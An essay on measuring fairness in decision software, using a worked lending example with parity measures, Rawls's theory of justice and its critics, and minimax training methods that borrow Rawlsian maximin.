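# Can fairness be measured? Theories of justice and the testing of software

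## What does it mean to require software to be fair?

Software fairness is the branch of computer science and engineering that deals with unjust treatment of people by computer systems. It usually studies systems that make or support decisions, such as which applicant gets a loan, which defendant waits for trial in jail, or which welfare claim an official reviews more closely. Engineers build such systems from requirements. A requirement states what a system must do or be, in terms that let someone check whether the system meets it. An example is "Each page loads within two seconds." "The system is fair" is not yet a requirement in this sense, because two people can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is fair.

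Engineers usually close that gap with a fairness measure, a quantity they compute from a system's inputs, outputs or users and present as showing how fair the system is. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) traces the practice to psychometricians who began studying the fairness of educational tests in the 1960s. It became a public controversy in 2016, when the news site ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending, wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk about twice as often as white ones. The program's developer responded with a different measure, which gave similar results for the two groups.

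Almost everybody favours fairness. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that researchers who mapped AI policy documents for the Council of Europe found that justice and fairness varied less across regions and cultures than any other notion. The same chapter calls both "essentially contested concepts". People share the word, and perhaps an abstract idea behind it, but disagree about what it demands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* finds the most plausible core definition in a sixth-century codification of Roman law, where justice is the constant will "to render to each his due". This leaves open what is due to whom. A fairness measure specifies that in terms of something countable, and people dispute how much of the original idea it captures.

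### One lender, four measures

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. In group A, 60 would repay a loan, and in group B, 30 would, so the groups' base rates are 60% and 30%. The lender's system approves 60 people in A, of whom 48 repay, and 30 in B, of whom 24 repay. Each applicant falls into one of four categories, depending on whether the system approves them and whether they would repay.

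| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, repays | 48 | 24 |
| Approved, defaults | 12 | 6 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 12 | 6 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 28 | 64 |

Most of the common fairness measures are fractions built from these boxes.

| Measure | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | approved ÷ all applicants | 60% | 30% |
| Correct share among the approved | approved who repay ÷ all approved | 80% | 80% |
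| True positive rate | approved who repay ÷ all who would repay | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | approved who default ÷ all who would default | 30% | 8.6% |

Each row yields a possible requirement: make the two groups' figures equal. Equal approval rates are called demographic parity, and equal correct shares predictive parity. Equality in the third row has two names, as *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2022) notes, "equality of opportunity" and true positive rate parity. The plainer name is safer, because the political philosopher John Rawls uses the other phrase for something quite different. (The second and third rows show the same percentages only because this system happens to approve exactly as many people in each group as would repay.)

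So the lender passes two measures and fails two. Better engineering won't fix this, because with these base rates no system that makes any good loans can pass all four.

*Classification*, a chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, defines the false positive rate as a share of the people who lack the property, here the 40 in A and the 70 in B who would default. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* wrongly describes it as a share of the people whom the system predicts to have the property. On that wording, the lender's rates would be 12 out of 60 and 6 out of 30, which is 20% in both groups, and the lender would appear to pass a measure that it fails.

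Mitchell and colleagues connect the choice between rows to a point of view. Comparing true and false positive rates means grouping people by whether they would repay a loan. This is closer to the standpoint of applicants, who want to know whether they have the same chance of a loan as similar people in the other group. Predictive parity groups people by the decision, which is the lender's standpoint, because the lender has only the prediction to go on when it decides. Demographic parity leaves out repayment altogether, which looks crude unless one suspects that the repayment data are mismeasured, or that they are accurate but record the effects of an earlier injustice.

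Even when a disparity is clear, it can be hard to tell which group it wrongs. Among applicants who would default, those in group A are three and a half times as likely to get a loan as those in group B. If a loan benefits even someone who defaults, this is unfair to group B. But Mitchell and colleagues point out that lending to someone who cannot repay may damage that person's credit score, in which case it may be unfair to group A instead.

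The example also includes information that no real lender has. A lender learns whether the people it approved repay their loans, but not whether the 110 people it refused would have, so the bottom two rows of the first table are assumed. A lender can calculate the approval rate and the correct share from its records, but to calculate the true and false positive rates it has to guess how many of the people it refused would have repaid.

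### Worse than others, or worse than one is owed

All four requirements compare group A with group B. In 1974 the American philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished cases where what a person is due depends on what other people get or can claim from cases where it doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a pie. John's rightful share depends on who else has a claim to the pie, unless somebody has already promised him all of it. A person who was treated worse than others has a comparative complaint, while one who was treated worse than they were owed has a non-comparative complaint.

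Parity requirements capture only complaints that one group is treated worse than another. If the lender scrapped its system and refused everybody, the approval rate, true positive rate and false positive rate would all be zero in both groups. This would satisfy three of the four requirements, and the fourth could not be calculated because there would be no approved applicants. But 90 people who would have repaid a loan would not get one.

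Under the original system there are 18 such people, 12 in A and 6 in B. Any of them could object to the refusal without mentioning the other group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists other complaints of this kind about algorithms: that they are less accurate than they should be, that they judge a person by the features of a group, that no human made the decision, and that nobody can explain it. Some writers would use "fairness" only for comparisons and "justice" for everything else. That convention is reasonable, but it doesn't change the refused borrower's complaint.

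The two kinds of claim can also conflict. In the encyclopedia's example, several candidates deserve an academic honour about equally, but there are too few honours for all of them. Honouring only some is a comparative injustice to the rest, while honouring none gives every candidate less than they deserve. Similarly, the lender could reach demographic parity by cutting its approvals in group A from 60 to 30. At least 18 people who would have repaid would lose their loans, and nobody in group B would gain one.

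Non-comparative requirements can also be measured. "Approve at least 90% of the applicants who would repay" sets a numerical target, and "send every refused applicant the reasons within thirty days" is easier to check than any of the four parities. Parity is popular more because the field grew out of worries about discrimination than because of what can be measured.

### Three claims about measures and fairness

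People who say that fairness can be reduced to a measure may be making any of three claims, some much stronger than others.

- The identity claim: being fair just is scoring well on the measure. Once the score is in, there is nothing further to find out.
- The guarantee claim: scoring well guarantees fairness. Fairness may be something other than the score, but a system with a good score always has it.
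- The evidence claim: the score is evidence about fairness. It should make us more or less confident, and other facts can outweigh it.

Anyone who accepts the identity claim must also accept the guarantee claim. But a person can accept the guarantee claim without the identity claim, and the evidence claim without either of the others.

To refute the identity claim, we only need two systems that score alike but differ morally. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) offers such a pair: one algorithm uses historical crime data to make decisions about police patrols, and the other processes video, which is evidence about a specific incident. Many people find the first troubling in a way that the second is not, even if the police require stronger evidence before acting on the historical data. Statistical criteria do not capture this difference. A defender of the identity claim could reply that the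 intuition is about the history of policing, not the algorithm. I doubt that helps, because the defender would be conceding that something besides the score affects whether sending the patrol is fair.

People also assume the identity claim without stating it. Computer scientists showed that certain measures conflict, and their finding became known as the "impossibility result". The critics Green and Hu, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, object that it is "mistaking the map for the territory" to treat a conflict between statistics as an impossibility of fairness in general.

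The lender example counts against the guarantee claim. Suppose the lender approves 60 people from each group, choosing carefully in A and at random in B. The approval rates match, but on average 42 of the 60 borrowers in B default, and the next lender to look at the records will find a group with a terrible credit history. The example adapts one from Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan about a company that hires carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the documentation of a software toolkit that computes these measures, repeats their example and warns that demographic parity does not automatically make a system fair.

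The natural response is a longer checklist. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that no finite checklist will do. They begin with criteria that compare an average across two groups. Take some function c of a person's features X; the criterion holds when

E[c(X) | group A] − E[c(X) | group B] = 0.

For demographic parity, c is 1 if the system approves the person and 0 if it does not. Smola and Smola represent the whole difference between the two groups' data as a vector, δ, in a space with infinitely many dimensions, and each criterion as a direction, v, in that space. A system satisfies a criterion when δ is perpendicular to v. If the groups differ at all, δ is not zero. If the system also satisfies every criterion on the checklist, δ is perpendicular to all of them. The direction of δ is then outside what the checklist covers, and the system fails a criterion that points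 in that direction. The proof takes a few lines and, unlike the older results about conflicting measures, holds even when the base rates are equal.

This result proves that a finite checklist cannot rule out every difference between two groups. If the only remaining difference were in shoe size, some criterion about shoe size would fail, but nobody would object. Concluding that the software is unfair requires a further premise, that the remaining differences may matter morally. That premise is plausible for groups with a history of unequal treatment, but it does not follow from the mathematics. Smola and Smola also show that well-chosen additions to the checklist shrink the largest difference that could remain, which is useful to an engineer who wants a reasonable test and does not need a guarantee.

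The remaining claim, about evidence, is the most modest of the three and the hardest to refute. *Causal Humility* (2026) treats a statistical disparity as evidence of a difference that someone still has to interpret and explain. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) adds that a gap should not trigger action by itself. The decision should also take into account the gap's size, the precision of the estimate, the number of people in each subgroup and the setting in which the system operates. The lender's false positive rates show why, since the rate for B is based on 6 people out of 70 and the rate for A on 12 out of 40. If these applicants are a sample from a larger population, a standard 95% interval runs from about 4% to 17% for B and from about 18% to 45% for A. The gap is probably real, but its size is very uncertain, and finding its cause would take a separate inquiry.

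Failing a test of fairness can also be stronger evidence than passing it. The philosopher Brian Hedden holds that one measure, calibration within groups, is necessary for fairness. An algorithm is calibrated if, among people with a given risk score, the same share turns out positive in each group and that share equals the score. On Hedden's view, an algorithm that fails this test is unfair, but one that passes may still be unfair. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman makes a weaker claim about the ratio of false positives to false negatives. She holds that a difference in this ratio between groups suggests unfairness but does not establish it. Hellman's measure would give no reason to suspect our lender, since the ratio is one to one in both groups (12 to 12 in A and 6 to 6 in B).

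### What engineers and human scientists mean by the word

*Fairness Across Fields* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2026), the best available comparison of how researchers define fairness, examines 45 literature reviews from software engineering and 25 studies from the human sciences. All 45 engineering reviews define fairness by the distribution of results, meaning that a system's outcomes should not unjustly favour or harm anyone. Nineteen also define it by how decisions are made, and 19 describe it as a formal property of the system (five do both). All 45 discuss fairness between groups, but only one lists measures of informational or interactional fairness.

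In the human sciences, 23 of the 25 studies treat fairness as a product of history and power. These researchers tend to ask how a technology shifts power between people more than whether a given system is fair. Valença and de Souza Santos had planned to put the same five questions to both literatures, but they dropped the question about metrics and criteria for evaluating fairness for the human sciences because they considered it not applicable.

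That decision is informative, but it also means that we cannot learn from the review whether human scientists measure fairness, which some do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work from the 1980s in which the social psychologists Lind and Tyler studied how much people care about fair treatment by institutions, as opposed to the outcome they get.

There are other reasons for caution. The engineering search covered six databases and included only literature reviews, whereas the human-science search used only Google Scholar and included individual studies. The inclusion criteria for the human sciences mention critiques of engineers' approaches, so that search was likely to find critics. The list of human-science disciplines runs from anthropology to media studies but omits philosophy, which makes the review a poor guide to what theorists of justice think. One person did the initial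 coding and a second reviewed it.

The counts are also slightly unreliable. In the text, 19 human-science studies present democratic participation as a benefit of fair technology, but the table lists 17. The text and table also differ on transparency and accountability (11 studies in the text, 8 in the table) and on gaps in accountability (13 and 14). The headline numbers do match the tables, and a few coding errors would not erase the contrast between 45 out of 45 and 23 out of 25, though a different choice of studies would be more likely to erase it.

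Taken at face value, the two literatures disagree less than the contrast suggests. According to Valença and de Souza Santos, the human-science studies emphasise that an algorithm may comply with fairness metrics and still be unfair. That contradicts the identity claim and the guarantee claim, but an engineer who holds only the evidence claim can accept it. Engineers have made similar points. Mitchell and colleagues list the assumptions behind the usual measures, which concern the system's goal, the population it applies to and the decisions available. The lender could have discouraged half of group B from applying without changing any of the four percentages, and no one could tell from those percentages that a longer loan at a lower interest rate might have suited many of the refused applicants.

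A sharper disagreement remains over ethical refusal, Valença and de Souza Santos's term for the view that some technologies, such as surveillance systems, cannot be made fair at all. Seven human-science studies defend this view. If it is right, a good fairness score for such a system is no evidence that anyone should build it.

Valença and de Souza Santos argue that no metric captures how an algorithm interacts with local violence and geography. Their example is Rio de Janeiro, where several Uber drivers died after navigation software sent them through areas controlled by militias. Their claim seems too strong. Anyone with a map of militia territory could compute the share of trips that the software routes through it and compare that share between drivers from different neighbourhoods. But nothing in the standard list of measures would prompt an engineer to do this, and an engineer who did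 not know the city would have no reason to look for such a map.

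## What does Rawls's theory of justice say, and does it contain a test of fairness?

None of the lender's four measures comes with a reason why the two groups' figures should match. Theories of justice offer such reasons. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) set out to replace utilitarianism, the view that institutions should produce the greatest total or average well-being. He objected that, under this view, a large enough gain for many people could justify taking away the freedom of a few. He called his alternative "justice as fairness". The name means that the right principles of justice are the ones people would agree to in a fair situation, not that justice and fairness are the same thing.

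### The original position

Rawls calls that situation the original position. It is a thought experiment in which people choose, once and for all, the principles that will govern their society's main institutions. They choose behind a "veil of ignorance", which means that nobody knows their own class, talents, religion or idea of a good life. They also don't know whether they are unusually afraid of risk, which generation they belong to, or how rich their society is. They do know the general facts of economics, politics and psychology.

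The veil stops people from proposing principles that suit themselves. In Rawls's example, a man who knew he was wealthy might propose that taxes for welfare are unjust, and a man who knew he was poor would probably propose the opposite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* illustrates the point with John Locke's seventeenth-century social contract, which has no veil. The parties to Locke's contract know who they are, and most of them, including all the women, could rationally give up their political rights in return for the benefits of government, leaving political power with a small class of propertied men.

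Rawls also assumes that the people choosing are rational, that they want as much as possible for themselves, and that they neither care about one another's interests nor envy one another. They all have the same information and the same reasons, so they have nothing to bargain over, and one person thinking carefully would reach the same answer as the whole group. Any impartiality in the choice comes from the veil rather than from kindness.

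The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical agreement binds nobody. If I would have sold you a painting for $100 on Monday, before I learned its value, you can't make me sell it at that price on Wednesday. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, the original position isn't meant to create obligations. It helps people work out what follows from convictions they already hold, for instance that nobody should get better terms for having been born rich.

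That reply works only for people who hold those convictions, and Rawls is open about this. He checks the principles that come out of the original position against firm judgments, such as that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust. Where the two clash, he revises either the judgments or the description of the original position. He writes that we want to define the original position "so that we get the desired solution". It is therefore a way of organising moral judgments, and someone who starts with different judgments may end up with different principles.

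### Two principles in a fixed order

Rawls argues that people behind the veil would choose two principles. The first gives each person an equal right to the most extensive system of basic liberties that everyone can have together. He lists the important ones: the right to vote and hold office, freedom of speech, assembly, conscience and thought, freedom from assault and arbitrary arrest, and the right to hold personal property.

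The second principle permits social and economic inequalities on two conditions. They must attach to positions that are open to all under "fair equality of opportunity", and they must work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. The latter condition is the difference principle. (Rawls adds that each generation must save a just amount for the next.)

Rawls's fair equality of opportunity is much more demanding than the measure computer scientists call "equality of opportunity". He wants people with similar talents and motivation to have similar prospects in life, whatever part of society they start in. The computer scientists' measure, true positive rate parity, compares people at the moment of decision. The lender in the earlier example met it by approving the same share of would-be repayers in each group, and would still have met it if poor schooling were the only reason so few people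 in group B could repay a loan.

The principles have a strict order: basic liberties, then fair opportunity, then the difference principle. Once a society can secure the basic liberties, no gain in income can make up for losing one, and the only good reason for restricting a liberty is to protect liberty itself.

Three possible economies, each with three groups of equal size, illustrate what the difference principle recommends. The figures are yearly incomes in thousands of dollars.

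| | Worst-off third | Middle third | Best-off third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Moderate | 25 | 40 | 60 | 41.7 |
| Steep | 15 | 60 | 120 | 65 |

If all three secure the same liberties and opportunities, the difference principle selects Moderate, because the poorest third does best under it. A strict egalitarian would prefer Equal, and someone who cared only about average income would prefer Steep.

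Rawls himself raises the objection that, under the difference principle, whether the rich may gain another billion dollars could depend on whether the poor gain or lose a penny. He answers that such choices won't arise in a society with equal liberties and open careers, where competition and widespread education keep large inequalities from lasting. This is a claim about how economies behave, and it could be false. In a preface dated 1990, he conceded that the case for the difference principle is "less evident" than the case for the principles that rank above it.

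### Planning for the worst

Rawls connects the choice of Moderate over Steep behind the veil with maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst result is best. He illustrates the rule with three decisions whose payoffs depend on circumstances that the chooser can't control.

| | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision 1 | −$700 | $800 | $1,200 |
| Decision 2 | −$800 | $700 | $1,400 |
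| Decision 3 | $500 | $600 | $800 |

Someone following maximin would pick decision 3, which guarantees at least $500. The example favors maximin more than it appears to, because a person who thought the three circumstances equally likely would also pick decision 3. It pays $633 on average, against $433 for each of the others. Choosing the best average can lead to a different decision only when circumstance 1, the bad case, has less than a one-in-three chance.

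Rawls accepts that maximin is usually a poor guide. He thinks it makes sense when three conditions hold together:

- The chooser has no sound basis for estimating probabilities.
- The chooser cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options include results that one could hardly accept.

He argues that the original position meets all three to a high degree. The veil removes any basis for estimating one's chances, his two principles secure a satisfactory minimum, and a society that maximised utility might severely restrict some people's liberty. The argument is more convincing for liberty than for income. A person could reasonably refuse to risk losing freedom of conscience and still accept some risk of earning $15,000 instead of $25,000 for a good chance of earning much more.

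The economist John Harsanyi thought the whole approach irrational. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi, 1975), he imagines a New Yorker with two job offers, a tedious and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means catching a plane, which might crash. Maximin requires the New Yorker to turn Chicago down, however small the risk and however good the job, and the same rule would forbid ever crossing a street.

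Harsanyi had proposed his own version of the original position in 1953, before Rawls wrote on the subject. The chooser assumes an equal chance of being each of the society's n members and maximises expected utility, where u₁ to uₙ are the members' levels of utility:

(1/n)u₁ + (1/n)u₂ + … + (1/n)uₙ

This is the society's average utility. A rational person behind the veil would therefore choose utilitarianism, the theory Rawls wanted to replace.

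Harsanyi argues that people's choices imply probabilities even when they refuse to use them. Suppose someone offers you a free choice between $100 if a certain candidate wins an election and $100 if that candidate loses. Whichever bet you take, you act as if that result were at least as likely as the other. People who follow maximin likewise act as if the worst case were certain or nearly so, and Harsanyi sees no rational justification for that.

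The Chicago example doesn't refute Rawls's argument, because airline passengers have a good idea of the risk, so his first condition isn't met. The assumption of equal chances is a more serious objection. Rawls replies that not knowing one's place in society is different from knowing that all places are equally likely. An equal chance inferred from ignorance is only an "as-if" probability, and people choosing for their descendants as well as themselves should want a firmer basis for their choice. They must also be able to keep the agreement if they turn out to lose by it.

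His other reply is that each utility in the formula is measured by a different person's values, so the sum isn't what any one person can expect, judged by their own values. Someone who cares about freedom of worship would not think it equally good to become a contented person without it.

Harsanyi answers both replies. He thinks comparisons between people are possible because the same psychological laws govern everyone's preferences. He also says the equal chances can express the moral principle that everyone's interests have the same weight, so they need not be a guess about probabilities.

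If so, the dispute is no longer about decision theory. Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that it never really was, because the two models represent different moral ideals, autonomy and reciprocity for Rawls and impersonality for Harsanyi. That seems right, so no theorem about rational choice will settle which original position is better. Computer scientists have since built maximin into the training of software, and psychologists have put volunteers behind artificial veils of ignorance, but neither kind of work can settle the question either.

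In practice the two theories may often agree. Harsanyi averages utility, and an extra dollar usually adds less utility for the rich than for the poor. Suppose a person's utility is −1 divided by their income in thousands, so that extra income matters much less as income rises. Average utility is then about −0.027 under Moderate and −0.031 under Steep, so Harsanyi's chooser also picks Moderate. Rawls notes that a reasonable aversion to risk might bring the average utility principle so close to the difference principle that the difference principle's simplicity would settle the choice between them.

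### What the principles apply to

Harsanyi argues against the difference principle with an example in which two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic for one. Patient A is otherwise healthy, while Patient B is dying of cancer and would gain a few months from the drug. Harsanyi says that B should get the drug under the difference principle, because B is worse off, but that A should get it according to common sense.

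Rawls's principles apply to what he calls the basic structure, which consists of the political constitution and the main economic and social arrangements, such as markets, property law and the family. He starts there because these institutions affect people's prospects deeply and from birth. He warns that the same principles may be wrong for private associations. He also expressly excludes the sharing out of goods among particular known people, so the principles don't apply to doctors handing out drugs.

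This answer defends Rawls's theory against the example but makes it harder to apply to software. A lender with 200 named applicants is more like the doctor than like a constitution. The theory would apply more readily to a scoring system that every lender in a country relied on, because such a system could shape people's prospects throughout their lives. Rawls admits that the boundary is vague.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that restricting the principles to the basic structure was too convenient for the well paid. Suppose a surgeon would be willing to work full time for $60,000 but threatens to cut her hours unless she gets $120,000. Paying her the higher salary helps the worst off, who need operations, so the difference principle appears to permit it. But the extra money is necessary only because she demands it, and it is hard to see how she could do that if she sincerely accepted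 the principle. A review of Cohen's later book, *Rescuing Justice and Equality*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes him as seeing "no good reason" why principles for the basic structure should not extend to individual choices within it. Cohen also pointed out that Rawls counts the family as part of the basic structure, although the law doesn't dictate most of what happens in families.

Scheffler (2006), in *Is the Basic Structure Basic?*, defends the restriction and denies that it leads to meagre redistribution or lets people be as selfish as they like. But if Cohen is right, wage data can't show whether an inequality is necessary in the sense that matters, because they don't record what pay the surgeon would have accepted.

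Robert Nozick criticised Rawls from the other direction in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Many principles of justice prescribe a pattern, such as equal shares, shares according to merit, or the greatest possible share for the worst off. Nozick asks readers to imagine a society that matches whichever pattern they favour. A million people then each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up $250,000 richer. The society no longer matches the pattern, even though everyone freely gave money that was theirs to give. To preserve a pattern, the state would have to keep stopping people from using their shares as they like, or keep taking back what others gave them. Nozick concludes that justice depends on history, that is, on whether people acquired their holdings and passed them on by legitimate means.

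Like Nozick, Rawls calls it a mistake to demand that every single transaction be just on its own, or to track the relative positions of individuals as they change. He applies the difference principle to the rules, including tax rules that Chamberlain knows before he sells a ticket, and holds that Chamberlain is entitled to whatever he keeps under just rules. Nozick would answer that such a tax still takes what the fans chose to give to Chamberlain. They disagree about which rules are just, but neither thinks that a list of who has what is enough to show whether a society is just.

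### A cake, a trial and a card game

Rawls's three kinds of procedural justice help show why such a list is not enough. They differ in whether there is a standard for the right result independent of the procedure, and in whether the procedure is sure to meet that standard.

Perfect procedural justice requires a standard for the right result and a procedure that is sure to reach it. Dividing a cake is an example. If equal slices are fair, the group can have one person cut the cake and take the last piece. That person will cut equally to get as large a piece as possible. Anyone can check the result by weighing the slices, without having watched the cutting.

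A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice. The right result is to convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence, but no set of rules always achieves this, even when everybody follows them. The lender's true and false positive rates fit the same model. Using these rates assumes that there is a right answer for each applicant, which is whether that person would repay, and the rates measure how often the system gets it wrong.

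Gambling is Rawls's example of pure procedural justice. If people bet voluntarily, on terms that favour nobody, and no one cheats, then the final distribution of money is fair, whatever it is. No further standard determines who ought to have won. But the result is fair only if the players actually made those bets. Almost any distribution could have come from a series of fair bets, and it would be absurd to call them all fair for that reason.

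Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla start a card game with $100 each, and Ann finishes with $250, Ben with $50 and Carla with nothing. At the next table, three other players start and finish with the same sums, but the winner has marked the cards. Any quantity we compute from the final holdings, such as the gap between richest and poorest, will be the same for both tables, so we can't use it to determine which game was fair.

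For pure cases, this refutes both the identity claim and the guarantee claim about any measure of outcomes. A weaker form of the evidence claim still holds. If Ann wins 900 out of 1,000 even-money hands, the others should look at the cards. But a careful cheat might win only 520, which an honest player could easily do. Examining the deck or filming the dealer would be more informative, and Rawls's argument doesn't count against measures of that sort.

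Rawls wants the distribution of income to be a case of pure procedural justice as well. Once the basic structure is just, the shares that result from people's work and choices are just, within limits, whatever they turn out to be. He sees a practical advantage in this, since nobody has to track the endless changes in particular people's fortunes. Utilitarians can't take this view, because they always judge a distribution by a separate standard, the greatest balance of satisfaction.

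Rawls also describes the original position as a use of pure procedural justice. This looks inconsistent, because he says that a fair procedure makes its result fair only if people carry it out, and nobody has ever been behind the veil. Part of the answer is that a card game has to be played because it can end in many ways, whereas the original position is supposed to have one rational outcome, which anybody can work out at any time by reasoning within its limits. If it allowed several rational outcomes, as the dispute with Harsanyi suggests it might, this defence would be hard to sustain.

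### What can be measured

The difference principle does require measurement at the stage when people choose or reform institutions, because they need to know how well off the worst-off group would be under each option. Rawls measures this in primary goods, which any rational person is presumed to want whatever their plans. The main ones are rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and he later adds the social basis of self-respect.

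He chose these over happiness so that citizens would have a public standard on which they could agree. People with different religions and ambitions can't agree on whose life is going best, but they can agree on who has more money or a wider choice of careers. The standard also asks less of the person measuring. A utilitarian has to add up gains and losses across everybody. Under the difference principle it is enough to identify the worst-off group and judge whether it would have more under one arrangement than under another. (The economist Amartya Sen objects that the same goods do less for some people than for others, such as people with disabilities.)

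Rawls says the group could be defined as everyone with roughly the income and wealth of an unskilled worker or less, or as everyone with less than half the median. He admits that any such definition is somewhat ad hoc.

An index of several goods also needs weights. Suppose the worst-off group scores 20 for income and 5 for authority at work under one arrangement, and 16 and 8 under another. The first arrangement is better if the two goods count equally (25 to 24), but the second is better if authority counts double (32 to 30). Rawls would set the weights by asking which combination it would be rational for a representative member of the group to prefer, and he grants that the answer relies on intuition. But only this group's index needs weights, and the index leaves out basic liberties, because everyone has them equally and they take priority.

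Even with a perfect index, a country's current figures alone could not show whether it satisfies the difference principle. The principle requires that the worst off do as well as they can under any arrangement consistent with the prior principles. Two countries might have identical distributions, though only one could raise its lowest incomes with a better tax law. To tell them apart, we would need a model of how each economy would respond to different laws. Economists build such models, but they disagree about the results.

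### Liberty before income

Strict priority makes it hard to combine liberty and income in a single score. Rawls calls his ordering "lexical" because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same.

Suppose that the extent of people's liberty, x, and the income of the worst off, y, can each take any value from 0 to 1. One society is better than another if its x is higher, or if the two have the same x and its y is higher. No weighted sum of x and y always gives this ranking. If the score is 1,000x + y, for example, a society that gives up 0.0001 of liberty for 0.5 of income loses 0.1 points and gains 0.5, so its score rises even though it has become worse. With a larger weight on liberty, the same thing happens for smaller losses of liberty.

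No cleverer formula will do. Imagine that some function u gave every combination a real number, with higher numbers for better societies.

1. At any level of liberty x, more income is better, so u(x, 1) is greater than u(x, 0). The scores at that level stretch across an interval with some length.
2. If x′ is a higher level of liberty, then even its poorest society beats the richest one at x, so u(x′, 0) is greater than u(x, 1). The interval for x′ lies wholly above the interval for x.
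3. Every interval on the number line contains a fraction. Pick one for each level of liberty. Since the intervals don't overlap, every level gets a different fraction.
4. Mathematicians can arrange all fractions in a list: first, second, third and so on. They can prove that no such list contains every number between 0 and 1. There are therefore more levels of liberty than fractions to give them, and u cannot exist.

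Rawls himself notes only that no *continuous* function can represent such an ordering in general. The argument above excludes discontinuous ones too.

The result depends on liberty varying continuously, and it is doubtful that basic liberties do. If liberty came in whole steps and income could be any amount from zero up, the score x + y/(1 + y) would work, because the income term never reaches 1 and so can't make up for a lost step of liberty. Rawls treats the basic liberties as a list that a society can secure in full. He has to, because if people could always increase liberty further, the later principles would never come into play. He compares his ordering to a series of maximisation problems, each subject to the ones before it. An engineer could write this as a procedure that discards every option that fails to secure the liberties, then discards those without fair opportunity, and ranks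 the rest by how the worst off do.

Any finite list of options can be scored. A committee with five draft constitutions, for example, can rank them by Rawls's principles and number them from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). But those numbers show only the order. The draft scored 4 might give the poorest citizens a few dollars more a year than the draft scored 3, while the draft scored 5 might add the right to vote. Averaging the scores would treat these two differences as equal.

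## What happens when Rawls's principles are written into code?

A machine learning model contains adjustable numbers called parameters, and engineers normally train it by searching for the values that give the lowest average error on past examples. A group that supplies a tenth of the examples gets a tenth of the weight in that average, so a model can serve that group badly and still do well overall. Rawls objected to utilitarianism for a similar reason, and some computer scientists have borrowed his alternative.

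To translate maximin into code, engineers divide people into groups and calculate the model's average error for each group g, written R_g(θ). They then look for the parameters that make the highest of these errors as low as possible:

min over θ of max over g of R_g(θ)

Rawls's chooser maximises the smallest benefit. An error is a loss, so the engineer instead minimises the largest error, a method called minimax. The training program gives extra weight to whichever group has the highest error, adjusts the parameters, and repeats until it can't reduce the highest error any further.

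Suppose that 90% of a speech recogniser's users have a common accent and 10% have a rare one. The engineers can build three models.

| | Errors, common accent | Errors, rare accent | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 4% | 20% | 5.6% |
| Model Q | 6% | 10% | 6.4% |
| Model R | 12% | 12% | 12% |

Ordinary training selects P and minimax selects Q. A requirement of equal error rates selects R, although R is worse than Q for everybody. Philosophers call this the "levelling down" objection to equality. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, give it as a reason for preferring maximin to strict equality. Making no more errors for one group than for another describes R, though people sometimes describe minimax fairness that way.

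The highest group error is easy to calculate, but no fixed value shows that a system satisfies minimax. An error of 10% for the rare accent might be the best anyone could achieve, or it might result from careless work. We can say that Q satisfies minimax only because we know all the alternatives, and engineers rarely do. Engineers could test the requirement "No group's error exceeds 10%", but that is a different principle, because it guarantees a minimum standard without requiring any improvement beyond it.

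### Protecting groups that nobody has identified

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, present their method as a direct application of Rawls, with accuracy as the resource to be distributed. They worried that poor service would get worse over time, because users who receive it tend to leave. The next version of the model then has fewer examples from people like them and serves those who remain even worse.

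In one example from Hashimoto and colleagues, a model must choose a single number for two groups. One group wants −1, the other wants 1, and each user's loss is the squared distance from the number they want. If the groups are the same size, choosing 0 gives the lowest average loss and treats both alike. If the second group happens to grow to 55% of users, the best choice on average becomes 0.1, which gives the second group a loss of 0.81 and the first a loss of 1.21. Hashimoto and colleagues assume that the share of users who stay is e^(−loss), so 44% of the second group stay but only 30% of the first. If each group also gains just enough new users to replace those it would lose if the groups were equal in size, the second group's share rises to about 55.5%, and the model's choice moves closer to 1.

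Minimax training would prevent this, but it requires knowing who belongs to which group, and many online services don't know their users' race or dialect. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore train the model against the worst reweighting of its data within a fixed distance. That distance is (1/α − 1)², where α is the share of users in the smallest group they want to protect. They prove that the average loss under the worst reweighting is at least as high as the average loss of any group of that size or larger. To train this way, the program can ignore every example whose loss is below a threshold and square the amount by which each remaining loss exceeds it. With a threshold of 0.5, losses of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 count as 0, 0.04 and 0.16.

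In a simulation with two groups that began at equal size, ordinary training usually caused one group's accuracy to drop rapidly after about 300 rounds. The new method kept that group's accuracy at around 80%.

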